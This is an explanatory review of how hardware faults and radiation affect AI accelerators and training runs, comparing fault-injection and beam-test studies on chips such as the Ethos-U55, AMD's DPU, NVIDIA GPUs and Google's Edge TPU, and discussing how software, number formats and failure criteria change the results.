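Eyeriss is a research accelerator whose elements each have their own small memories for weights, inputs and partial sums. Li, Hari and colleagues, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, modified a neural network simulator to follow Eyeriss's order of calculation. They injected 3,000 single-bit flips into each hardware component, one per run, and tested four image classifiers in six number formats. Their summary of the results gives these probabilities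 that a flip changed the top answer:

| Network | 32-bit floating point | 16-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| NiN | 1.62% | 0.28% |
| AlexNet | 0.38% | 0.32% |

Changing the format made NiN almost six times less vulnerable but made no clear difference to AlexNet. The gap between the two AlexNet figures was smaller than the study's error bars, which were at least 0.11 percentage points.

Overall, the number format mattered more than the choice of network. The largest difference was between two 32-bit formats. The one with 21 bits for the whole part of a number and 10 for the fraction had 260 times as much silent corruption as the one with 5 and 26. Li and colleagues call these formats floating-point in their list of findings, but the bit counts match two *fixed-point* formats in their methods section, in which each bit position has a fixed place value. Flipping the highest bit of the whole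 part changes a number by about a million in the first format and by 16 in the second.

### Arm's Ethos-U55

The Ethos-U55, a small neural processor for devices such as wearables and security cameras, comes in versions with 32, 64, 128 or 256 multipliers. If the smallest version divides its work evenly, one defective multiplier does 1 in 32 of the multiplications, compared with 1 in 65,536 on the first TPU.

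Faults outside a chip's multipliers can do more damage than faults inside them. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024), Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues injected over 2 million temporary bit flips into the chip's register-transfer level (RTL) code for each of three networks, two for images and one for speech. The most vulnerable part was the traversal unit, which keeps inputs in the right order as they pass through the output-stationary design. The activation unit, which processes finished sums, has almost the same area but was far less vulnerable. The circuit that moves data in and out of the chip has twice the area of the weight decoder, but the two were about equally vulnerable because the chip reuses its data and rarely fetches more.

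The smallest version produced the fewest silent errors. A larger array also changes how the chip divides a calculation, and this changed how vulnerable the other units were. An evaluator therefore can't measure one multiplier and scale the result up to a bigger chip. Tyagi and colleagues also estimate that the same design would have 3.3 times fewer silent errors on average if Arm's customers made it with a 7-nanometre manufacturing process instead of a 16-nanometre one.

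All four versions missed the error limit that the researchers derived from ASIL-D, the strictest level of the car safety standard ISO 26262. They started from a limit of 10 FIT (failures per billion hours) for the whole chip that contains the U55. They then gave the U55 a share of this limit in proportion to its area, which they put at 12 percent for the smallest version. This comes to 1.2 FIT, or one wrong answer in 10 quadrillion inferences at 0.3 milliseconds each. (The paper prints 0.12 FIT, but its limit per inference matches 1.2.)

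The U55's allowance depends on its share of the chip's area, so whether it meets the limit depends partly on the rest of the chip. In a chip with ten times the area, an identical U55 would get a tenth of the allowance and miss the limit by more, even though it made no more errors. To meet the limit, all versions needed a duplicate traversal unit, a duplicate weight decoder, and some protection for the other units.

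### AMD's processing unit on an FPGA

A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. Its configuration memory determines what each block of logic does and how the blocks connect. If a particle flips a bit in this memory, it can disconnect a wire or turn a working multiplier into a defective one. The circuit then stays wrong until somebody reloads the configuration, so a temporary fault can act like permanent damage.

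Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, tested AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), a ready-made accelerator design for such chips. They flipped 5,000 configuration bits, one at a time, and ran 14 image classifiers on 500 images with each fault. For comparison, they also flipped single bits in the networks' weights in software:

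| Effect of the fault | Configuration bits | Weights in software |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.07% | 0.13% |
| scores change but no answers | 0.28% | 50.14% |
| up to 10% of answers change | 5.92% | 24.51% |
| more than 10% of answers change | 6.61% | 25.22% |
| crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% |

Many configuration bits don't control any active logic, which explains most of the harmless faults. When a fault did have an effect, the pattern was similar for all 14 networks on the DPU but varied widely between networks in the software test.

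Buccellato and colleagues' conclusion that software tests underestimate the impact of faults is true only of faults that have some effect. Nearly half of such faults on the DPU changed more than 10 percent of the answers, compared with a quarter in the software test. If harmless faults are counted too, the share of faults that did such severe damage was almost four times as high in the software test as on the DPU. The software networks also used 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the DPU uses 8-bit integers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the number format.

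*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a proton beam test of a different FPGA accelerator, one with a 16×16 systolic array. The chip classified pictures in batches of 100. In one batch, it classified the first 61 correctly and then labeled the remaining 39 "bird", although none of the test pictures showed a bird. It ran at its usual speed, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The errors continued until the scheduled reload at the end of the batch.

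A researcher could count this run of 39 wrong answers as 39 errors or as one. Memon and colleagues count one, because a single corrupted state probably caused all 39, and they note that earlier experiments on similar chips followed different rules. The count also depends on the testing procedure, since reloading the chip after every picture would have shortened the run.

### Analogue and photonic chips

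Some experimental accelerators don't calculate with bits, so researchers can't test their calculations by flipping a bit. *Towards Functionally Robust AI Accelerators*, by Banerjee, Chen and colleagues, describes grids of *memristors*, components whose adjustable electrical resistance represents a weight. A memristor stuck in its "on" or "off" state resembles a stuck bit. But a broken connection or a short circuit can give the weight a value outside its normal range, which no pattern of bits would produce. Reading or writing one memristor can also disturb its neighbours.

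Photonic chips multiply by splitting beams of light and shifting their phase, so their typical fault is a slightly wrong angle. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a small photonic network that normally recognised 87 percent of handwritten digits, then added random errors to all its phase shifters and beam splitters. When the phase errors had a standard deviation of about 27 degrees, accuracy fell to 10 percent, no better than guessing. These errors affect every component at once, so the damage can't be compared with that from one flipped bit.

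### Why the results are hard to compare

An evaluator often cannot compare two designs by injecting the same fault into both, because they have no part in common where the fault could be injected. A weight-stationary array has a weight register in every element, a GPU has a scheduler for its thread groups, the Ethos-U55 has a traversal unit, and an FPGA has configuration bits. An evaluator can flip one random bit in each chip, but the flips will land in different kinds of circuit.

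The damage also depends on the number format. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128, far less than a flip can change a floating-point weight. In Kundu and colleagues' tests with 8-bit weights, lowering accuracy by 1 to 2 percent took 250 flipped sign bits per layer on handwritten digits and 40 on pictures of clothing. A GPU supports several formats, so its measured fault tolerance depends on which one the evaluator chooses. Across the 7,664 training runs in Tyagi and colleagues' *LLM-PRISM*, certain formats and certain faulty circuits made training fail even at moderate fault rates.

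Built-in protection also varies, and the same kind can work differently on two chips. Gnad and colleagues report neutron-beam results for two generations of NVIDIA GPU with error-correcting code (ECC) on and off. A harmful error here is a silent one that changes the network's answer. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate because the published ratios are rounded.

| GPU and network | Silent errors with ECC, relative to without | Harmful share, without → with ECC | Harmful errors with ECC, relative to without |
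|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, YOLOv1 | 0.2 | 8.0% → 61.1% | 1.5 |
| Kepler, Faster R-CNN | 0.1 | 5.5% → 25.0% | 0.5 |
| Kepler, ResNet-200 | 0.2 | 8.0% → 15.5% | 0.4 |
| Ampere, ViT B16-224 | 0.4 | 7.7% → 2.4% | 0.1 |
| Ampere, ViT B16-384 | 0.3 | 8.0% → 3.9% | 0.1 |
| Ampere, ViT L14-224 | 0.2 | 37.3% → 10.0% | 0.05 |

ECC removed roughly 85 to 95 percent of the harmful silent errors on the newer Ampere GPU, but on the older Kepler GPU it removed only about half for two networks and none for YOLOv1. The Ampere GPU ran only vision transformers and the Kepler GPU ran none, so the difference could come from the chip, the networks or both.

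Outsiders often can't find out why two chips respond differently to the same fault, because the designs are secret. AMD, for example, supplies the DPU in a form that hides its circuits. Even researchers who have a GPU's RTL code could need up to 10,000 days to simulate the faults in one layer of an image network, according to Gnad and colleagues.

The choice of unit also affects the comparison, because error rates per bit, area, hour and inference can each favour a different chip. A calculated rate also depends on how often researchers assume that a bit flips. For NVDLA, He and colleagues assumed 600 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops, while the Ethos-U55 study used 50. Using 600 for the U55 would make its estimated error rate from those flips 12 times as high, with no change to the chip or its software.

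### Giving different chips the same test

With a particle beam, an evaluator can give two chips the same workload and the same radiation without having to match up their parts.

Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022), in *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*, came close to this at NASA. They compared Intel's Myriad X, in a USB stick, with Google's Edge TPU, in a small module. Both ran the same set of models, including the image classifier MobileNetV2 and networks for analysing spectral images from space. The researchers then estimated how often radiation would interrupt each device on a mission far from Earth:

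| Source of the interruption | Intel Myriad X | Google Edge TPU |
|---|---|---|
| heavy ions | 0.083 per day (one in 12 days) | 0.017 per day (one in 59 days) |
| protons | 0.0035 per day (one in 286 days) | 0.00035 per day (one in 7.8 years) |

The proton comparison is fairer because the researchers tested both chips at the same facility, with protons of the same energies. For the heavy-ion test, they removed the Intel chip's packaging but couldn't remove Google's, so they tested Google's chip at a different facility. They describe the two chips' sensitivity to heavy ions as similar, despite the nearly fivefold gap in the estimated rates.

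Intel makes the Myriad X in a 16-nanometre process, and Casey and colleagues thought the Edge TPU was made in a similar one, so they expected similar results. They couldn't explain the tenfold difference in the proton results because too little is public about how the chips work inside.

The totals also depend on what counts as an interruption. Casey and colleagues at NASA included cases where a device kept running but persistently gave wrong classifications. Memon and colleagues counted only the seven cases where the work stopped, and listed wrong outputs separately. By NASA's definition, the 39 birds would probably have been an eighth interruption.

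A fair comparison also requires the same kind of radiation. Researchers often report a *cross-section*, the number of events divided by the number of particles per square centimetre. Memon and colleagues recorded seven interruptions at about 43 billion protons per square centimetre, a cross-section of roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. NASA tested another accelerator, the SAKURA-II, with heavy ions, which deposit far more energy in a chip than protons do, and measured cross-sections of up to 10⁻⁴ square centimetres. That is about 600,000 times as high, but because the radiation differed, it doesn't show that the SAKURA-II is less reliable. A better comparison is with its predecessor, the SAKURA-I, and NASA chose the networks YOLOv5 and ResNet-50 partly to make that possible.

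The ChipIr neutron beam in Britain has tested several kinds of accelerator, including NVIDIA GPUs, an AMD DPU (in *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022)) and Google's Edge TPU, but using the same beam doesn't make the results comparable if the workloads differ. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) ran six vision transformers on the Edge TPU there. The larger of two standard models had five times the error rate of the smaller one on the same chip. If two chips ran different models, a gap of that size could come from the models rather than the chips.

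These experiments needed a lot of beam time. Coelho and colleagues' tests, which also covered smaller parts of the models, took more than 266 hours in the beam. This is equivalent to about 29 million years of natural exposure. (The paper says 258 billion years, but the beam's strength shows that this should be 258 billion hours.)

A whole-device test can also end up measuring the parts around the accelerator. Casey and colleagues exposed the Intel and Google devices to gamma rays until the devices failed. They failed by losing their USB connections, and the models' accuracy never changed. In the proton test of the FPGA accelerator, all nine failures occurred with a wide beam that also hit the memory chip and other parts of the board, and none occurred with a narrow beam aimed at the main chip. The wide-beam runs came later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation, so Memon and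 colleagues could not tell whether the memory caused the failures.

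## How the software stack, the trained model and the task change the result

Even on a single chip, the effect of a fault depends on the software, because the software determines which circuits the computation uses. The trained network and its task then affect whether the error changes the answer. Two research groups can therefore inject identical faults into identical chips and report different results.

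### From a line of code to a circuit

Researchers usually write neural networks in a *framework*, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. One line of code might call for a convolution, which slides a small set of weights across an image. The framework, often with a compiler's help, turns that line into kernels for the chip. It may have several algorithms for the same operation, and it may fuse several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results stay in registers instead of going to memory.

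The choice of algorithm can change how far an error spreads. Take a filter with three weights (g₁ to g₃) that passes over four inputs (d₁ to d₄) and gives two outputs. The direct method needs six multiplications:

y₁ = d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ + d₃g₃

y₂ = d₂g₁ + d₃g₂ + d₄g₃

The Winograd algorithm, a common shortcut, needs only four:

m₁ = (d₁ − d₃) × g₁

m₂ = (d₂ + d₃) × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/2

m₃ = (d₃ − d₂) × (g₁ − g₂ + g₃)/2

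m₄ = (d₂ − d₄) × g₃

y₁ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃

y₂ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄

One wrong product spoils only one output with the direct method, but with Winograd an error in m₂ or m₃ spoils both. A wrong weight does the same damage with either method, apart from rounding, because the formulas are mathematically equivalent. An experimenter who injects faults only into the original weights will therefore see little difference between the algorithms, even if a broken multiplier would affect them very differently.

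The number format also affects the result, because a GPU uses different circuits for different formats. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that one of ByteDance's defective GPUs multiplied matrices incorrectly in FP32 but correctly in BF16.

The mix of instructions in a kernel also affects the result. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* estimates a language model's overall vulnerability from its instructions:

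V = sum of (share of each instruction type × probability that a fault in it causes a failure)

Suppose 80 percent of the instructions do arithmetic, with a failure probability of 10 percent, and 20 percent calculate memory addresses, with a failure probability of 50 percent. V, the weighted average, is then 18 percent. If a better compiler halved the share of address calculations to 10 percent, V would fall to 14 percent on the same chip. In the paper's tests of six models, the estimate came within 24 percent of the measured value for five and within 30 percent for the sixth. The estimate tended to be too high because the formula treats instructions as independent when they are not.

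The same experiments show that models can crash for different reasons on the same GPU. Faults in GPT-2, an older language model, more often produced out-of-range memory addresses, while faults in the newer Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 more often produced invalid register numbers. The paper suggests that the newer models' heavily fused kernels, which put more pressure on the registers, may be part of the reason.

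### One network in two frameworks

Bolchini and colleagues built their benchmark suite to show such influences. They describe every experiment by its framework, hardware platform, task, dataset, training process and number format. The suite contains 16 convolutional networks based on 11 architectures. Fifteen classify small pictures or German traffic signs, and one, DeepLabV3, does *segmentation*, labelling every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to.

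The team trained each network in PyTorch and converted it to TensorFlow with the same weights and almost the same accuracy. They then injected the same list of stuck-at faults into the FP32 weights of both versions, about 16,600 faults for each classifier. The whole campaign took 38 days of continuous computing. Bolchini and colleagues give these examples in the shorter paper on the suite:

| Network | Outcome | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
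|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | masked | 41.65% | 46.65% |
| DeepLabV3 | masked | 79.9% | 88.69% |
| DeepLabV3 | critical | 1.35% | 2.31% |

The TensorFlow version of DeepLabV3 had more masked faults but also more critical ones, so which framework looks better depends on which type of fault is compared. The margin of error was 3 percentage points, but the comparison is more precise because both versions received the same faults.

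TensorFlow also masked more faults than PyTorch in all the other ResNets, by 4 to 7 percentage points, but PyTorch masked over 15 points more in MobileNetV2. The rate of wrong predictions hardly differed between the two frameworks. The gap was at most 0.006 points for MobileNetV2 and most of the ResNets, and the largest gap was 0.28 points.

Rounding can explain why the masked share changes so much more than the share of wrong answers. The suite counts a classifier's fault as masked only if the scores stay exactly the same. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4, and a fault turns one 0.4 into 0:

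| Order of addition | Without the fault | With the fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100 | 100 | masked |
| (0.4 + 0.4) + 100 | 101 | 100 | score changes |

The same fault changes the sum in one order of addition but not in the other. In either order, it is unlikely to change which class has the highest score.

Bolchini and colleagues suspect that PyTorch and TensorFlow chose different convolution algorithms for DeepLabV3, which users can't prevent. For the classifiers, the GPU may also have caused the difference, because the PyTorch experiments ran on one NVIDIA GPU model and most of the TensorFlow experiments ran on a newer one. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the framework.

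The ResNet20 figures also look too low, since both are below 50 percent. Each bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, and one of those faults matches the stored value and has no effect, so any framework should mask about half of a random sample. The paper doesn't explain the shortfall. The fault list may have left out some of the harmless faults, or the faulty and fault-free runs may have rounded differently, which would make harmless faults appear to change the scores.

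### Training the same network again

Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can also differ in resilience. Bolchini and colleagues trained ResNet-20 five times on the same pictures, reaching about 91 percent accuracy each time, and injected the same faults into all five versions. The share of wrong predictions differed by 0.28 percentage points between two of the versions, or 465,556 predictions out of 166 million. That difference is small, but only about 1 percent of faults changed the top answer in the exhaustive test of ResNet-20.

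The *optimiser*, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, also seems to matter. Training with the popular optimiser Adam led to at least 12 percent more masked faults than training with the simpler SGD, and to fewer wrong predictions. But there were only five trainings in total, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

The choice of model can also change how effective a protection method appears. Xia and colleagues tested one error detector on two language models during training, using the same numbers of corrupted values for both. It caught 71 percent of the faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 63 percent in Qwen3-0.6B. The number of corrupted values had a larger effect. When it increased from 10 to 100,000, the detection rate rose from 43 to 86 percent in Llama and from 41 to 78 percent in Qwen.

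A shared suite removes one of these problems, since everyone can test the same weights. But it tests only software faults in those weights, and Bolchini and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of faults in the processor would depend on how each layer is implemented. Their hardware axis lists CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and other chips, but the published results don't compare their fault tolerance. The suite also has no language models, and its only number format is FP32.

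### Finding a correct run

Rounding also makes it hard to define the golden run. In the three-digit example, 100 and 101 are both legitimate results of the same sum. A real training run contains an enormous number of such sums, and the order of addition can change between runs.

Zheng and colleagues measured this problem at ByteDance, where engineers replay suspicious training steps to find defective GPUs. Some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. A failed network card can also change the order in which the GPUs combine their results. In one experiment, the team trained the same model on different numbers of GPUs and tracked the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Moving from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than adding a faulty GPU to the group of 64 did. The training software divides the work differently and uses different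 fused kernels at each scale.

Engineers who replay a job on a smaller cluster therefore can't tell from the loss whether the hardware is faulty. Even on a cluster of fixed size, the loss isn't very sensitive to errors. When the team changed 10 percent of the values in the calculation by up to 10 percent, the loss changed by less than 5 percent at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

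ByteDance made training deterministic, so that healthy GPUs produce identical bits every time. Its engineers fixed the random numbers, the choice of kernels and the order of communication, and rewrote some kernels. The time per training step changed by less than 0.01 percent, and debugging time fell by 70 percent. An exact golden run is therefore practical, at least for a company that can rewrite its own kernels. But if a company normally trains with other kernels, a deterministic test may not use the circuits that its real jobs depend on.

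Monitoring a calculation closely can also change the number of errors. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared defective machines with healthy ones. One defective machine rarely made an error in 4,000 steps when they checked the results of each part of every layer, but its results were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. They think the extra checks left the hardware less busy and so less prone to errors, though the run with fewer checks also used a model with twice as many layers. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that error rates on two defective GPUs fell when they added heavy monitoring.

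A golden run is no easier to define for a language model that answers questions, because these models normally choose each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) turned off this randomness and always took the most probable token, so that any change in the output would come from the injected fault.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that token probabilities in BF16 and FP16 varied with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the *batch size*, which is the number of prompts the model processes together. FP32 largely removed the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which covers three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, explains that batch size matters even on a single GPU because other prompts in the batch can change the order of operations. A fair comparison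 of two vendors' chips would therefore need a separate golden run (a fault-free reference run) for each chip, with the same batches on both.

### When a segmented image has failed

For segmentation, Bolchini and colleagues call a fault masked if every pixel keeps its label, tolerable if less than 1 percent of the pixels change and no class of object appears or disappears, and critical otherwise. A fault in a segmentation model can count as masked even if it changes the scores behind the labels, but a fault in a classifier cannot. The 79.9 percent for DeepLabV3 and the 41.65 percent for ResNet20 therefore measure different things.

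The rule can also rate the same fault differently depending on what else is in the image. If a fault erases a pedestrian who covers just 50 of an image's 10,000 pixels, it is critical if that was the only pedestrian but tolerable if there is another elsewhere in the image, because the class "pedestrian" is still present. A driver would probably consider the fault critical in both cases.

Turco writes in *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability* that criticality in segmentation is difficult to define. The project's researchers labelled 68,000 pairs of street images and faults by hand as critical or not critical. They built an automatic test that compares the area, position, symmetry and shape of the predicted regions with preset limits. The test agreed with the human labels for 99 percent of the critical cases and 98 percent of the others. It is a promising way to turn human judgement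 into a repeatable rule, though the data come from one network and one set of street scenes.

### When a text has failed

A text can change without becoming wrong. Suppose a language model's fault-free answer to an addition problem is "The total is 42."

| Answer with a fault | Any token changed? | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The total is 42. | no | no |
| The sum is 42. | yes | no |
| The total is 43. | yes | yes |

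*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* uses the strict criterion for silent corruption, which counts any changed token. Its experiments flipped bits in registers on an NVIDIA A100 while six small language models ran. On average across the models, one flip caused silent corruption or a detected error in 21.7 percent of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6 percent. Of 200 silent corruptions examined, 89 percent came from wrong numbers and 11 percent from wrong memory addresses.

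In separate tests, the researchers counted how often the models still gave correct results on six tasks. With eight flips per run, some models still solved an arithmetic problem about 60 percent of the time. GPT-2's success rate on a passage from Wikipedia fell from 68.6 percent to below 10 percent as the number of flips rose. The paper concludes that long texts are more vulnerable than reasoning tasks. But the difference could come from how success was scored, because an arithmetic problem needs only a correct final answer, while the score for a passage depends on the whole text. The tests also used single items rather than whole datasets.

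The effect of model size depends on the measure. One study compared a larger and a smaller model from each of three families (GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3). The larger model was less vulnerable in all three families when silent corruption and detected errors were added together, but it was less reliable in 11 of the 18 comparisons across six tasks.

Huang and colleagues tested three language models on 13 tasks, using the more lenient criterion of task accuracy. They flipped bits in weights or in the results of calculations, and chose when each fault occurred. Faults did more harm while the model was processing the prompt or producing the first token than later in the answer, because every later token builds on the earlier ones. The lengths of the prompt and the answer can therefore change the measured failure rate. If faults strike at random times, most will land in the less sensitive stage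 when a model generates a long answer to a short prompt.

### When a training run has failed

Training raises a further difficulty, because the product is a model rather than an answer. Researchers often judge a language model by its *perplexity*, which measures how badly it predicts a text. If the loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the correct tokens, then

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better.

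In their *LLM-PRISM* study, Tyagi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch 7,664 times, simulating one faulty GPU among 16 NVIDIA H100s. They first injected stuck-at faults into a simulation of the H100's circuits and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced such patterns in the training software at a chosen rate, from one training step in a thousand to every step. They left out faults that the chip would have corrected or reported.

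Perplexity varied by up to 1 percent between fault-free runs, so the team counted a model as changed only if its perplexity differed from the baseline by more than 1 percent. These results are for the smaller of two models. The first column of percentages is the remainder after subtracting the other two. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
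| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format and FP16 as the least, because perplexity varied least among the FP8 models. But FP8 also had the most crashes, and crashed runs have no valid perplexity, so they don't count toward that variation. Ranking the formats by the share of unharmed runs exactly reverses the order. A company might therefore prefer FP8 if it worries more about a silently damaged model, or FP16 if it worries more about lost computing time.

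The paper's explanation for the ranking is doubtful. It attributes the large but finite errors in FP16 to a wide range of values, even though FP16 has a much narrower range than BF16.

Training programs usually skip an update if the loss is NaN or infinity, and this check also changed the outcomes. With the check on, many FP16 runs recovered that would otherwise have crashed. Some damaged models still passed the check because their errors never produced a NaN. A reader can't interpret a crash rate without knowing whether the check was on.

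Gradient clipping is another such setting. If the norm of the *gradient*, the list of corrections from one training step, exceeds a limit, the software shrinks the whole gradient:

clipped gradient = gradient × (limit ÷ norm)

Gradient clipping scales down the corrections in a training step when their combined size, or norm, exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1 and a norm of 4, every correction shrinks to a quarter. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that clipping prevented most of the severe damage from injected faults. In one experiment without clipping, a single corrupted gradient stopped the model from learning altogether. But if a fault makes the norm infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero, and the software discards every correction in that step, including the correct ones.

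The team, from the Technical University of Berlin, trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one NVIDIA L40S GPU. They flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions, usually in about one training step in ten. In the first tests, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Each 32-bit register held two BF16 numbers, so the sensitive bits were 10 to 14 and 26 to 30. In the inference experiments on the A100, bit 30 was the most sensitive. A list of dangerous bit positions is therefore useful only if it also gives the number format.

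### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that Amazon's cloud service had withdrawn because they silently made errors. Most researchers don't have access to such machines. The team paired each withdrawn machine with a healthy one and used a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. This made healthy machines give identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

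When the researchers trained a language model from scratch, the loss on every defective machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one. The weights still drifted apart, at a similar speed on most machines, even though the machines' error rates were very different. In one test, the worst machine got 2.9 percent of the values in one part of the calculation wrong, while others made no errors. The distance between the weights can show that an error has occurred, but it is a poor way to rank hardware. The researchers think that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that the training process itself determines how fast the paths separate.

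They also *fine-tuned* an existing model, Mistral-7B, training it further for particular tasks. The table gives the share of test questions on which the resulting model disagreed with the one fine-tuned on the healthy machine. For comparison, the first row shows a model the team fine-tuned on a healthy machine with the training data in a different order.

| Machine | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenBookQA |
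|---|---|---|---|
| healthy, different data order | 6.7% | 56.8% | 18.7% |
| defective, no. 5 | 0% | 34.9% | 14.1% |
| defective, no. 6 | 100% | 36.8% | 16.3% |
| defective, no. 7 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| defective, no. 11 | 4.5% | 38.5% | 15.6% |

Machine 5 caused no visible harm on the first task but changed a third of the answers on the second, while Machine 7 showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who tried only one task could have declared either machine healthy, depending on the task.

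Except for machine 6 on CosmosQA, the defects changed fewer answers than shuffling the data did. Accuracy didn't reliably reveal defects either. On OpenBookQA, the model from defective machine 11 scored 87.1 percent, higher than the 83.8 percent scored by the model from the healthy machine. But a defect can still ruin a model. Machine 6's loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model got every question wrong.

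### Which results can be compared

| Study | Faults | Test | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* | 1 to 8 bit flips in registers | answering, one A100 | any changed token, or a detected error |
| Huang and colleagues | bit flips in weights or results | answering | accuracy on the task |
| Tyagi and colleagues | recurring error patterns from simulated circuits | training, 16 H100s | perplexity off by over 1%, or a crash |
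| Altenbernd and colleagues | recurring flips of a chosen bit | training, one L40S | rise in the loss, distance between weights |
| Ma and colleagues | real defects | training and fine-tuning, one machine | difference from a healthy machine |

The failure rates from the two question-answering studies can't be compared directly, because a changed token may leave the answer correct. Finding out how often that happened would require the full outputs.

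The two fault-injection studies of training are easier to compare, because a loss converts directly into a perplexity. Altenbernd and colleagues varied how often a fault occurred in one sensitive kernel of their smallest model. The fault-free loss was 4.30, and the last column is calculated from the losses:

| Steps with a fault | Loss | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 | none |
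| 1 in 100 | 4.33 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 | 60% |
| every step | 7.38 | about 2,100% |

Tyagi and colleagues detected no effect when faults occurred in up to 1 in 100 steps, but found damage at 1 in 20 and above. Both studies therefore indicate that rare faults do little harm and that damage starts when faults occur in somewhere between 1 and 10 percent of steps. The Berlin team's 3 percent rise at 1 in 100 would count as a change under the *LLM-PRISM* criterion, but the team deliberately chose a harmful bit and kernel. They also had only one GPU, so every gradient came from faulty hardware.

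The studies disagree about where in a training step faults do the most harm. Each step has a forward pass, which makes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients. In the Berlin study, faults in the backward pass caused almost all the measurable damage to the loss. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass were among the most likely to crash a run, while faults in the weight gradients did little harm.

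The number of GPUs may explain part of the disagreement. With 16 GPUs, the software averages 16 sets of weight gradients. If the correct value is 1 and the faulty GPU sends 1.5, the average is only 1.03. Averaging doesn't protect against very large errors, because a value of 10³⁰ would still be about 6 × 10²⁸ afterwards. It also doesn't explain the difference in the forward pass, which could come from the fault models, since the Berlin team flipped single bits and the *LLM-PRISM* patterns could corrupt many neighbouring values at once. Testing this would mean running both kinds of fault in the same training software.

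All three training studies found that a model's weights can change substantially while its loss looks normal, but they differ on whether this matters. Tyagi and colleagues report in *LLM-PRISM* that even models with near-normal perplexity scored lower on two language tests. Ma and colleagues found that most of the models trained on Amazon's defective machines did about as well as the one trained on a healthy machine. They also shuffled the training data on a healthy machine to see how much results ordinarily vary between training runs. The same check on the two language tests would show whether the lower scores in *LLM-PRISM* exceed that variation.

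## What tests of real chips in data centres find and miss

Large data centres run enough accelerators that real defects turn up regularly, so researchers can study them without injecting faults. But operators test chips to find and remove defective ones. The number of defects they report therefore depends on how thoroughly they test as well as on how many chips are defective.

### Tests before and after a chip goes to work

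Factory test equipment feeds patterns of 0s and 1s into a new chip's circuits and compares the results with the correct ones. Manufacturers also run ordinary programs on the chip. During *burn-in*, they raise its voltage and temperature so that weak parts fail before the chip ships. Manufacturers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical, according to Mitra and colleagues. The company that assembles the server may test it for a couple of days, and the operator can run further tests before giving the machine any work. One option is a vendor diagnostic, a test program from the chip's maker, such as NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD).

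Many defective chips still get through. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million of Google's chips have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with industry targets of 100 to 500. About 1,000 in every million silently corrupt data. The paper calls defective chips that pass the factory tests *test escapes*. For one type of server, it shows how Google found the defective machines:

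| How Google found them | Defective machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| a few days of tests after installation | 479 | 12% |
| later tests, in idle time or during maintenance | 1,099 | 29% |
| crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
| checks built into software services | 393 | 10% |

Each row counts only machines that the methods above it missed. Software checks might have found many of the machines in the rows above if they had come first, so the last row doesn't show that they are weak.

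Under one of Google's rules for suspicious events, engineers suspect a CPU core if its machine crashes at least five times in 30 days, at least 80 percent of the crashes happen on that core, and they occur in at least three different functions. The last condition helps rule out software bugs, which would probably keep causing crashes in the same function. In over 70 percent of cases, further tests showed that the suspected core silently corrupted data.

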